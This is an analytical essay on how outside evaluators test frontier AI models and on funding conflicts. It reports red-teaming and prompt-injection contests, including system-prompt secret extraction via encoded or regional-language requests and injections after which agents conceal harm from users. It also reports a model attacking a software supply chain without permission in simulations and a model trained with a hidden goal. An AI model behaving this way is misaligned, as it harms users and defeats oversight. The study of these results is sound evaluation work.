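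GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, as Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported. If the runs were independent, 12 successes out of 12 imply with 95% confidence that its true success rate on this network is at least

0.05^(1/12) ≈ 78%.

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

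The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. UK AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security staff were defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models a head start. UK AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. The result supports the second part of OpenAI's definition fairly well, but it is weaker evidence for the first part, which concerns many real systems. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones, and none in the most difficult class.

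UK AISI's result came about three months after GPT-6 Astra's release, so it had no influence on the decision to release the model. It was also a fairly easy test of OpenAI's honesty. A "Critical" rating requires the company to adopt stricter safeguards, even for internal use, so OpenAI would have been more tempted to rate Astra too low than too high.

Outside agreement is more useful when the developer's own rating is reassuring, as it was for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI rated one level lower, at "High". UK AISI tested the model before release, and it completed the easier range in one of ten attempts but failed to complete a separate simulation of an industrial control system. The institute judged that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once inside, which is consistent with the lower rating. But the model's scores were still rising at the largest computing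 budget UK AISI allowed, so the test may have underestimated its abilities.

UK AISI's evidence on GPT-6 Astra's alignment is less favourable than OpenAI's. OpenAI's safety overview described the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within the limits of its task. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour. UK AISI had reason to look closely at such behaviour because agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations in July. On 28 September, it reported that in simulations Astra attacked the software supply chain without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

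Both results can be true, since a model may behave better in everyday programming and worse in a simulated cyberattack, where it is also more capable of causing harm. But someone who had read only OpenAI's summary would have expected the opposite result from UK AISI's test. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings, and UK AISI's finding soon provided a good example.

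### Which findings become public

These cases show that outsiders can find serious flaws that a developer has missed, but not how often they do. Most of the cases became public with the developer's consent, often in the developer's own words. OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts of the government tests on the same day in September 2025, and reported fixes for nearly every flaw they described. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute had deep access, but refers readers to the companies' websites for the details.

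A hypothetical example shows how misleading such a selection could be. Suppose outsiders run 100 tests. In 70 they find nothing, in 20 they find a flaw that the developer repairs, and in 10 they find one that it can't repair or would prefer not to discuss. The developer publishes half of the repaired cases and a tenth of each of the other groups, for a total of 18 tests.

| | All 100 tests | The 18 published tests |
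|---|---|---|
| Tests that found a flaw | 30% | 61% |
| Flaws that the developer repaired | 67% | 91% |

The published tests make outside evaluators look twice as successful as they are and make the developer look better at fixing problems. Nobody knows the real proportions, and developers may publish far more or far less than this.

Unpublished findings are hard to document, but contracts let developers withhold some of them. METR acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol's risks that depended on non-public information. METR adds that it was free to publish anything that depended only on public information, and that OpenAI's review didn't lead it to change any conclusions. But when no report has been published on a model, readers can't tell whether the evaluator found nothing, found something it couldn't publish, or never tested the model.

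When a model is missing from METR's results, the reason is often harmless. METR publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it considers reliable, but it doesn't have the capacity to test every model. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 were all absent.

Uneventful results do reach the public when an evaluator tests nearly every new model from a developer. Apollo Research lists 16 assessments that appeared in system cards between August 2024 and July 2026, and about seven of them are mainly reassuring. The selection bias is probably smaller there than in accounts of attacks on safeguards, where a team that finds nothing after a month has little to announce. But 12 of the 16 assessments concern OpenAI's models, three Anthropic's and one Meta's. The list omits developers that never hire Apollo, regardless of how their models behave.

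The findings described here come from government institutes and from organisations working under agreements with the developers. None comes from a lab funded by an unrestricted gift. Gift-funded labs may still have made findings, but they usually publish ordinary research papers, which may mention a donor only in the acknowledgements. Microsoft's 18 gifts are also too recent to have produced much.

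Such a lab also could not have made most of the findings, because they depended on access to unreleased safeguards, models with fewer refusals, or private records of a model's reasoning. The vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent are a partial exception. CAISI attacked the released product, so a university lab with the right specialists could have looked for the same flaws using an ordinary subscription, though without CAISI's early look at how the system worked.

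## Whether in-house and outside teams look for different flaws

US CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had missed, but a second team of OpenAI employees might have found them too. Cases like this can't show whether outsiders look for different flaws or just add more people to the search. Comparisons across many models and testers are better evidence, but none is conclusive.

### What developers and outsiders report

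The largest count so far, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), covers AI's effects on society, such as bias, privacy and pollution. It examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 sources that appeared after release. Outsiders alone produced 211 of the later sources.

The researchers scored how much detail each source gave on seven topics. A source got 0 if it reported no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

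Much of this gap probably comes from how the researchers found the outside evaluations. They searched for peer-reviewed papers on each topic, so every paper they found covered the topic it was scored on, while a developer's report scored 0 on every topic it left out. A developer that matched the outsiders' detail score of 2.64 on 29% of the topics and ignored the rest would average 0.29 × 2.64 ≈ 0.77, which is the score developers got.

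The developers' scores are more useful for seeing which topics they neglect. The table combines the quarterly averages that Reuel and colleagues published, giving each quarter a weight equal to its number of models. It covers only the reports that came out with the models, which average 0.56 overall. (The 0.77 presumably includes evaluations that developers published later.)

| Topic | 2022 (17 models) | January to September 2025 (47 models) | All years (186 models) | Can outsiders study it without the developer's data? |
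|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 1.12 | 0.81 | 0.91 | Yes |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.72 | Yes |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Environmental costs | 1.71 | 0.23 | 0.66 | Only partly |
| Financial costs | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.54 | Only partly |
| Privacy | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.28 | Partly |
| Data and moderation workers | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.12 | Hardly |

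Developers and outsiders both covered sensitive content, such as hate speech and violence, more consistently than any other topic. Here the two groups seem to look for much the same thing. One interviewee said companies focus on toxic output because it could damage their reputation.

Reporting on environmental costs has dropped most sharply. Many developers used to report their energy use and emissions, so they evidently can. According to another interviewee, the environment has become "a touchy subject" and companies don't want to look bad. Outsiders can't fill this gap well, because they rarely know how much computing power a company used or where its data centres are. They do much better on bias and unequal performance, which they can test with access to the model alone.

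Developers and outside evaluators both pay little attention to the people who label training data and moderate content. About 8% of developers' reports mention these workers, and outsiders have hardly studied them. Outsiders also tend to overlook less popular models, because they mostly evaluate popular ones, especially those made in America.

A developer may have tested for problems that its report doesn't mention. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) drew on the work of Microsoft's red team and concluded that "responsible AI harms", such as offensive and biased output, are pervasive but difficult to measure. A team with that experience may know a lot about bias without having a number to publish.

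The count also leaves out the dangers that worry developers most. Reuel and colleagues excluded joint evaluations with UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research because these mainly concern other subjects, such as biological weapons. Developers publish a lot about those subjects, so a count that included them might look quite different.

Some evidence suggests that developers concentrate on a fixed list of dangers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the written safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and their policies kept mainly to set categories such as weapons and cyberattacks. Companies may do more than they promise. OpenAI, for example, often lets its outside testers explore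 freely. But if the policies are a fair guide to practice, outsiders should be most useful when they test for dangers that aren't on the list.

### Language and region

Languages other than English are an obvious place to look for neglected flaws. In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, brought together 54 experts in subjects such as linguistics and sociology, from nine Asian countries, to test four models for cultural bias. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes the tests, which covered models from Anthropic, Cohere, Meta and AI Singapore.

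Each country's team tested three of the models under code names, in English and in a regional language. The participants posed as ordinary users instead of attackers, and IMDA limited them to three prompts per attempt. They flagged answers they considered biased, and trained annotators then decided whether they agreed.

Participants flagged 829 answers as biased in English and 1,380 in their regional languages. Annotators agreed with 49.2% of the English flags (408) and 67.2% of the regional-language flags (927). IMDA concluded that the models did significantly worse in every regional language except Mandarin and Hindi than they did in English.

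These percentages cover only the answers that someone flagged, so they are not failure rates. The annotators also differed, since IMDA's staff and associates judged the English answers, while each country appointed a native speaker to judge the regional ones. If the native speakers were more likely to notice an insult, the gap would widen even if the models behaved identically. The difference in the number of biased answers is harder to explain away, though the participants' fluency probably contributed to it.

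A Thai example shows how fluency can help testers find flaws. Participants told a model that a Thai idiom about an old chicken and a snakehead fish describes a stubborn, domineering older woman. The idiom usually refers to a skilled, experienced person, but the model accepted the insulting definition and elaborated on it. A tester who relied on translation software would have had no reason to doubt the model's confident explanation.

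IMDA repeated the exercise in January 2026 with a better design and more than 80 participants from 14 countries. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes seven simulated AI apps, each holding a secret piece of text. Participants tried to extract the secrets from an English version and a regional-language version of every app. The extracted text either matched the secret or did not, so the result did not depend on an annotator's opinion. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded for each type of attack.

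| Attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Wording a request so that the app misses its purpose | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Asking for the secret in an encoded or altered form | 21.6% | 52.5% |
| Using authority, politeness or social convention | 37.6% | 26.3% |
| Hiding the request inside another task | 46.3% | 47.3% |

The apps were much weaker in regional languages than in English against encoded requests, but slightly stronger against social pressure. That is surprising, since local knowledge of manners and authority should help an attacker most when applying social pressure. The regional figures are averages across countries, so results for languages such as Khmer and Chinese may differ widely. A participant who had already broken the English version of an app could also try the same trick on the regional-language version.

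IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), an early summary of the findings, reports that one participant needed 58 techniques and more than an hour to extract a secret in English. In Khmer, a simple question about "special words" worked immediately. The two successful prompts weren't translations of each other, so the wording may explain part of the difference. In GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026), Darshini Ramiah, who helped organise the exercise, said her team could not be sure which words or sentence patterns had made the difference in another Khmer attack.

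Skill in one regional language doesn't seem to carry over to others, so a company can't cover Southeast Asia by hiring one good linguist. Vietnamese participants solved their easy tasks within 30 minutes, but had much less success when they tried Vietnamese prompts on apps in other languages, such as Malay.

*Toxicity Red-Teaming* (Hu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) presents safety tests for Singapore's low-resource languages, and Singapore AISI describes a joint exercise with Japan and the United Kingdom to improve evaluations across languages. GovInsider reports that the technology arm of Kasikornbank, a Thai bank, expected a routine check when it submitted a chatbot that explains staff benefits to a Singaporean testing programme. But when testers asked about the stock market in Thai, the chatbot named specific shares in a way that users could take as investment advice.

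There is fairly strong evidence that safeguards work less well in many languages. The evidence that testers have to be outsiders is much weaker, because a Khmer speaker on a developer's staff could have asked about special words just as easily. The results do support Microsoft's plan to recruit regional experts for its alliance. IIT Madras, Balaraman Ravindran's university, was India's partner in both exercises.

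### Public competitions

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan ran a public competition sponsored by UK AISI and several developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for a share of $171,800 in prizes. They tried to make AI agents break their rules in 44 scenarios, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records.

The participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. They got every model to misbehave in every way the organisers had asked for. Hidden prompt injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. Developers had entered several of the models before releasing them, so they could learn about these weaknesses before customers did.

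*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder contest on the same platform. An attack generally counted only if the agent did something harmful and then gave the user no hint of it. The 464 participants succeeded 8,648 times against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Comparing such rates with a developer's own results is risky, because the same contest can produce very different rates. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the attacks that participants submitted for judging. An in-house team with a 10% success rate could look better or worse than the contestants, depending on what it counted as an attempt. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examines when rates like these can serve as measurements of safety.

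The number of successes kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, but participants may have been reusing a fairly small number of weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so an attack that differed from an earlier one by a comma could count as another success. They also found attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

The contests also have a limitation that more participants wouldn't fix. The organisers designed the scenarios with developers and UK AISI, and in the later contest they told participants exactly which harmful action to aim for. Outsiders could find ingenious ways to reach that goal, but they had no reason to look for harms the organisers hadn't thought of. Fixed targets therefore work against what *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes as the main aim of red teaming, which is a complete view of the ways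 a system can do harm.

*STAR* (2024) points out that testers with open instructions tend to look for familiar or easy flaws, and that their attacks reflect their own experience. Adding more testers can produce many copies of the same attack and leave other areas untested. Rewards for quick, easily recognised successes make this worse.

Contests have since become regular. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the developer Reflection published with its Beam model, lists six editions of the later contest between the end of 2025 and August 2026. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week public bounty for attacks on the software that runs commercial agents. Developers may learn more about their actual products from this bounty, but it again sets the type of attack in advance.

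### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public models. The testers came from outside the company whose models they were testing, but they had the skills and tools of an in-house team. Both companies relaxed some of their safeguards so that the tests could run.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The Claude models did very well when a user's request conflicted with the developer's instructions, but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In a test designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made up more answers.

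Anthropic tested o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), o3 behaved best, while the other three were more willing to help with misuse, such as making drugs. VentureBeat reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI found reasoning models resistant to jailbreaks and general chat models such as GPT-4.1 easier to misuse.

The in-house teams at OpenAI and Anthropic seem to look for many of the same flaws, with some differences. OpenAI had already seen similar results for its reasoning models, and it said that the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched its own research priorities, though a company has some reason to say this about a rival's findings. Anthropic also tested areas that OpenAI hadn't given priority, including whistleblowing, bizarre behaviour, and "Spirituality & Gratitude".

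One of OpenAI's tests shows how a comparison can be misleading. Human red teamers had found conversations that made OpenAI's models disobey their developer's instructions. OpenAI replayed these conversations to Claude, and Claude did better than o3. OpenAI did not find this surprising, because the red teamers had designed the attacks for its own models. If they had spent the same time on Claude, they would probably have found different conversations that worked.

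### Why outsiders' findings look new

In all of these exercises, outsiders differ from in-house teams in more ways than who employs them. UK AISI often has better access than contestants do. The experts in Singapore had half a day, while a developer's staff may have months. A Thai linguist and a security engineer have different skills and will probably choose different goals. Outside and in-house teams may also test different versions of the model.

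Testing a model with one team after another can make the teams appear to look for different flaws even when they are identical. Suppose a model has 100 flaws, and an in-house team finds half of them. The company repairs those 50 and releases the model. A second team with the same skills and habits then finds half of the remaining flaws, or 25. All 25 are new to the company, so the second team appears to be especially good at finding what the first one missed.

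If the company had given the second team the original model, the team would have found 50 flaws, about 25 of them already on the first team's list, so it has no special talent for finding what the first team missed. Most outside testing happens after at least some in-house testing and repair, so outsiders' findings will tend to look new regardless of who the outsiders are. Anthropic deliberately strengthened this effect when it told UK AISI and US CAISI which vulnerabilities it had already documented. That was a sensible way to improve the safeguards, but it makes the institutes' findings useless for measuring overlap.

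### A fair comparison

A fair test would give an in-house team and an outside team the same model version, access and number of hours. The company would not fix any flaws until both had finished, and neither team would see the other's results. Both teams would need similar experience, because otherwise the test would mainly compare their skill. Each team could choose its own goals, since different goals may be outsiders' main contribution.

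Judges would then compare the two lists without knowing which team had written which report. They would need to agree beforehand on when two findings count as the same flaw, because otherwise ten rewordings of one jailbreak could count as ten flaws. One reasonable rule is that two findings match if a single repair would stop both.

Matching hours also takes some care. The original *Constitutional Classifiers* paper estimated the total hours worked in Anthropic's first contest on its classifiers partly from participants' own reports, and warned that participants may have overstated their hours. Timed sessions would avoid relying on these reports.

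Randomness is a bigger difficulty. In Singapore, participants saw the same prompt extract a secret on one attempt and fail on another. Suppose both teams think of an attack that works half the time, and each tries it once. There is a 25% chance that both succeed and a 50% chance that exactly one does. So in two-thirds of the cases where the flaw is found, only one team finds it, even though both had the same idea. Each team should therefore run an attack several times before giving up on it, and the judges should check the logs for attacks that one team tried without success.

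The company would also need a second in-house team for comparison, because even two groups of colleagues find somewhat different flaws. Suppose the first in-house team finds 40 flaws. A second in-house team finds 30, of which 20 are already known, so it adds 10. An outside team also finds 30, but only 12 are already known, so it adds 18. Any additional team of that size would have added roughly 10, so the benefit of using outsiders is the other eight.

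### Estimating what both teams missed

The overlap between two lists can also help estimate how many flaws nobody has found. Biologists use the same method to count animals that they can't all catch. Let N be the total number of flaws, n1 and n2 the numbers that the two teams find, and m the number that appears on both lists. If the teams work independently and every flaw is equally easy to find, the second team should find the same share of the first team's flaws as of all flaws:

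m / n1 = n2 / N, so N = n1 × n2 / m.

If one team finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 12 are common to both, the estimated total is N = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. Together the teams know of 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 flaws, which leaves an estimated 42 undiscovered. Chance can change the estimate a lot when the overlap is small. If the teams had shared nine flaws, N would be 133, and if they had shared 15, it would be 80.

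When both teams use the same attacks, they find the same flaws. This raises m and makes the estimate too low, so the model seems to have few flaws left to find. When the teams specialise in different areas, they rarely find the same flaw, and the estimate is too high.

To see how large these errors can be, suppose that a model has 50 security flaws and 50 bias flaws. The in-house team finds 70% of the security flaws and 10% of the bias flaws, or 40 in total. An outside team with similar habits finds 50% of the security flaws and 10% of the bias flaws. An outside team that specialises in bias finds 10% of the security flaws and 50% of the bias flaws. Both outside teams find 30 flaws, but they lead to very different estimates.

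| Outside team | Flaws in common | Flaws known | Estimated total | Estimated to remain | Actually remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, with all flaws equally easy | 12 | 58 | 100 | 42 | 42 |
| Similar habits | 18 | 52 | 67 | 15 | 48 |
| Specialises in bias | 6 | 64 | 200 | 136 | 36 |

The outsiders with similar habits produce the most reassuring estimate even though they leave the most flaws undiscovered, while the specialists, who leave the fewest, produce the most alarming one. A company that used the estimate to decide whether to release a model could therefore end up preferring outsiders who resemble its own staff. Separate estimates for security and bias would work better. In this example, each would be the correct 50, whichever outsiders the company used.

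*Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version of this method for ordinary software. One team reviews the code, the company leaves the flaws that team finds in place, and a second team looks for them. The company can also plant flaws and see how many its testers find. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes something similar for AI. Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, then asked teams of researchers who didn't know the goal to investigate. Planting flaws avoids having to guess the total, but planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than those that arise by accident.

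*Vulnerability Forecasting* also cautions that an estimate may have little value if programmers change the code quickly. An estimate for a model that its developer keeps retraining could likewise be obsolete within a month.

No published study appears to have compared in-house and outside teams in this way on an AI model, although *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) called for experiments with red teaming both within and across organisations. The closest evidence is still a study of web browsers by Atefi and colleagues, in which insiders and outsiders reported different types of flaw. Its findings may not apply to language models, and it did not give the two groups equal time or access.

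Developers already have some of the data needed to compare the flaws that in-house and outside teams find. Gray Swan shares the attacks from its later contests with the developers whose models were tested, and a developer could check them against its own records. This comparison would be rough, because the developer may have fixed many known flaws before the contest began. Once its specialist network is running, Microsoft could make a better comparison by giving the network and its AI Red Team the same unreleased version of Copilot for two weeks and fixing nothing until both had finished.

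## Whether evaluators paid by a company can be independent

A developer can influence outside testers by choosing whom to fund, controlling access to its models and approving what they publish. Testers who hope for more funding may also soften their wording without being asked.

Each of these can give an evaluator a conflict of interest, which is a reason to be partial, whether or not the evaluator acts on it. Conflicts are much easier to find than bias, and most of the evidence on technology companies is about conflicts.

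### Four kinds of influence

The table shows which kinds of influence apply to the usual terms of each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Choice of evaluator | Control of access | Approval of publications | Hope of future money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted gift | Yes | Little, if the lab uses public models | No | Yes |
| A company's own project grant | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Grant from a pooled fund | Little | Little, if the project uses public models | No | Weak |
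| Contract with an assessor | Yes | Yes | Usually, for non-public information | Yes |
| Government testing | No | Yes, before release | Often, for non-public information | No, but a hope of future access |

A company's choice of which evaluators to fund can change what the public learns, even if every researcher is honest. Suppose 100 labs each publish one paper a year on AI safety. Half use methods that find a serious flaw 60% of the time, and the other half use methods that find one 20% of the time. Overall, 40% of the papers report a serious flaw. A company then funds 20 labs from the second group, and each publishes two extra papers. The funding lowers the share of papers reporting a serious flaw to 34% (48 of 140) without changing any lab's results.

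If the company had funded 20 labs from the first group instead, the share would have risen to 46%. Who picks the recipients inside the company matters, because a red team that wants to learn about its own weaknesses has a reason to choose those labs, while a marketing department has a reason to choose the others. At Microsoft, the AI Red Team leads the alliance, which is mildly reassuring.

A company's control over access to its models affects even evaluators who take no money from it. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers take part in outside testing voluntarily, so an assessor who wants to test the next model has a reason to avoid findings that might annoy the company. A research lab that loses Microsoft's money can apply to Google or a charity, but only OpenAI can provide an unreleased OpenAI model.

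Approval of publications, which OpenAI's contracts require, is the most direct kind of influence, and the easiest to check if the contract is public.

How much an evaluator needs a company's future business depends partly on how many other clients it has. Brundage and colleagues note that rules in other fields treat a client as a possible threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. An auditor whose clients all pay the same amount would need at least seven to stay under 15%, and at least eleven to stay under 10%. Few companies develop frontier models, so a specialist auditor could easily exceed these limits. It could earn more from other kinds of client, or the AI industry might need a higher limit.

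### Evidence from medicine

The strongest evidence on funding bias comes from studies of drugs and medical devices. Cochrane's 2017 review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* draws on 75 papers that compare manufacturer-sponsored studies with studies that had other sponsors.

Sponsored studies found that the product worked 1.27 times as often as other studies did (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). They reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the independent studies had favourable conclusions, about 67% of the sponsored ones would. At that ratio, about a quarter of the favourable conclusions in sponsored studies are in excess of what the independent rate would produce:

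1 − 1/1.34 ≈ 25%.

Cochrane rates the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. It could not draw a conclusion about reports of harm, because the estimated ratio of 1.37 had a confidence interval from 0.64 to 2.93, which includes 1 (no difference).

By the usual standards, the sponsored studies did about as well as the others at assigning patients to treatments and following them up, and better at blinding (hiding who received which treatment). But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often, at 0.83 times the rate of other studies.

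Companies may sponsor studies of products they already have good reason to believe in, which could explain part of the difference. Cochrane still concludes that an industry bias exists that standard checks can't explain. For instance, a manufacturer could run an otherwise flawless trial that compares its drug with too low a dose of a rival.

AI evaluators face similar choices. An evaluator who gives a model one attempt per task instead of 15, or uses a simple harness instead of a good one, can carry out every step correctly and still make the model look safer than it is.

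### Technology companies and academics

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) examined the public records of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could determine, 77 (52%) had received grants or awards from large technology companies at some point. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics, 19 (58%) had.

The funding of another 118 professors was unknown. The overall share would be 29% if none of them had received company money and 73% if all of them had.

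In the same data, the share among everyone working on AI was also 58% (48 of 83), so the higher share among ethics researchers doesn't show that companies targeted them. If past jobs, internships and doctoral funding also count, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers had some financial link to these companies. This mostly shows how hard it would be to find an AI ethics expert at a leading university who had never had such a link.

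Abdalla and Abdalla worry that companies influence which questions researchers ask, though they say they are not questioning anybody's integrity. They compare this influence with that of the tobacco industry's Council for Tobacco Research, which paid for a good deal of sound science but spent most of its money on work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. One industry-backed project looked at whether keeping pet birds caused lung cancer. Documents released through litigation later revealed the industry's motives. No comparable documents exist for technology companies, and Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that these companies intend to distort research. They also concede that the comparison is imperfect.

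Counting papers gives a much lower figure than counting professors. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 10% acknowledged industry funding, while 51% acknowledged public or non-profit funding.

The two findings are compatible, because a professor who wins one company award in 20 years is permanently counted as funded, even though most of her papers may have nothing to do with the award. The 10% figure is also a minimum, because it includes only funding that researchers acknowledged. The data end in 2022, before most of the current spending on AI.

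In Gnewuch and Ruas's study, about 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with no funding. This may be because companies fund better labs. Gnewuch and Ruas did not measure whether the papers' findings favoured the companies that paid for them.

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), the most worrying of the newer studies, used public records to check 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for author ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Under the journals' disclosure windows of three to five years, 49% of the papers had a tie that should have been disclosed, but only 20% revealed one anywhere in the text. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie.

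This definition is broad. It includes having written a paper with a company's employee, which was the commonest tie, and a tie to Google counts even if the paper is about X. But the search also missed a lot. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared the CVs of journal editors with public records, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. (Only 8% of the missing years involved Microsoft, while Meta accounted for 61%.)

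Company support was also concentrated, with the top tenth of authors having 79% of all the years of funding and collaboration. Ties were especially common in research on people who share misinformation, and rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. Companies might prefer research that looks for the problem in their users, but scientists who study platform dynamics might also need less help from them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show the money caused the difference.

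### How far the evidence applies to AI testing

None of these three studies compares the conclusions of AI evaluators who take a developer's money with those of evaluators who don't. Such a comparison would need many evaluations of the same models with similar access, and few of these exist so far. The 1.34 figure from medicine is therefore a reason for suspicion, but it should not be applied to a system card.

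The evidence from medicine is most relevant to assessors who reach an overall judgement about a model. A developer gains a lot if the assessor concludes that a model poses no substantially greater risk than its predecessor, and mixed test results can often be summarized in either a calm or an alarming way. Conclusions match results less closely in sponsored medical studies than in unsponsored ones, which suggests that readers should look at an assessor's numbers before its conclusion.

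Red teamers have a different incentive, since they succeed by finding flaws. A bug bounty pays only when someone finds a flaw, and a firm that charges for a month of attacks and reports no flaws may look like poor value. Red teamers' private reports are therefore more likely to exaggerate a flaw than to hide one. The developer usually wants to hear about a flaw it can repair in a day. The risk of bias seems greatest when a finding could delay a release or trigger expensive safeguards.

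Other people can also repeat many AI tests cheaply once a model is public, which is rarely possible with a drug trial. This discourages evaluators from exaggerating, but it doesn't help when a test depends on unreleased versions, private safeguards or records of a model's reasoning.

Even a strong incentive to please a company doesn't always stop evaluators from criticizing its work. Apollo Research, working under an agreement with Anthropic, advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic published the advice.

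The study of social media is more relevant to Microsoft's gifts, which are more likely to influence what researchers study than what they conclude. Microsoft's two main themes, attacks on AI and defenders' use of AI, are worthwhile, but neither would lead a researcher to ask whether Microsoft released a product too early or how much electricity it uses. The gifts are $25,000 per lab, so the effect is probably small.

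### A documented tie in the alliance

In announcing Emily Tseng's gift, Pistorius also mentioned her earlier fellowship at Microsoft Research. By the standard that Bak-Coleman and colleagues used, Tseng would disclose both ties in any paper she writes about Microsoft's products over the next few years.

A company's funding of a former employee is not evidence of bias. Someone who has worked on safety inside a company may know better where its systems are weak. A rule against funding former employees would exclude many of the people most qualified to do the work.

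### Ways to protect independence

No single remedy deals with all four kinds of influence. The recipient of an unrestricted gift still hopes for another one, though a longer commitment would help. A professor with five years of guaranteed funding has less reason to worry about the company's opinion than one whose money runs out in three months.

Pooled funds reduce a company's influence over which evaluators get money, and they give evaluators less reason to please a company in the hope of getting more. This holds only if the donors stay out of funding decisions, which is less certain at the AI Safety Fund now that the donors' industry body runs it.

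Publishing contract terms helps readers judge how sceptical to be, though it doesn't remove any of the company's influence. Evaluators have begun to set common terms through the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, SecureBio, RAND and others founded in December 2025. Under its first standard, AEF-1, evaluators must disclose financial dependence, and their payment should not depend on results. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms to stop developers from shopping around for the most accommodating auditor.

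Evaluators can also refuse payment, as some of OpenAI's assessors do. They then have no fee to hope for, but they can still hope for access to the next model, and someone else has to pay their salaries.

Disclosure takes little effort and is clearly worth having, but the research on social media suggests that voluntary disclosure works badly, since fewer than half of the papers with a company tie revealed it. A public register kept by the companies would be more reliable than hundreds of separate acknowledgements, and Microsoft could start by listing all 18 labs and the amount each received. Abdalla and Abdalla consider disclosure too weak and favour eliminating or sharply reducing financial relationships between companies and the academics who study them. That would protect independence, but in AI it would also deprive outside researchers of much of their access and money.

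Governments can pay evaluators without developers' money. Brundage and colleagues put UK AISI's annual funding at £66 million and its technical staff at more than 100, making it much larger than METR or Apollo Research. But government testers still depend on developers for early access, and governments have their own reasons for secrecy. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that the US administration would share its framework for vetting frontier models only with a select group of companies. The public can't judge a test well without knowing what the testers are looking for.

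Charities have preferences too, and a foundation that considers AI an existential threat may be more interested in alarming results than in dull ones. Google once questioned the research of a group that criticized it because Oracle, another technology company, funded the group. Google had an obvious interest in raising this conflict of interest, but the point is fair, and it also applies to research that Google funds.

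Brundage and colleagues discuss several ways to pay auditors without the company under audit choosing or paying them. Insurers could pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. A regulator could run a shared pool, the industry could pay a levy, or large customers could contribute. They recommend none of these yet because there is little evidence on how well they work. In theory, a levy with auditors assigned by a regulator looks the most promising, because the company can't choose its auditor and the auditor has much less hope of winning repeat business.

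### Legal and voluntary duties

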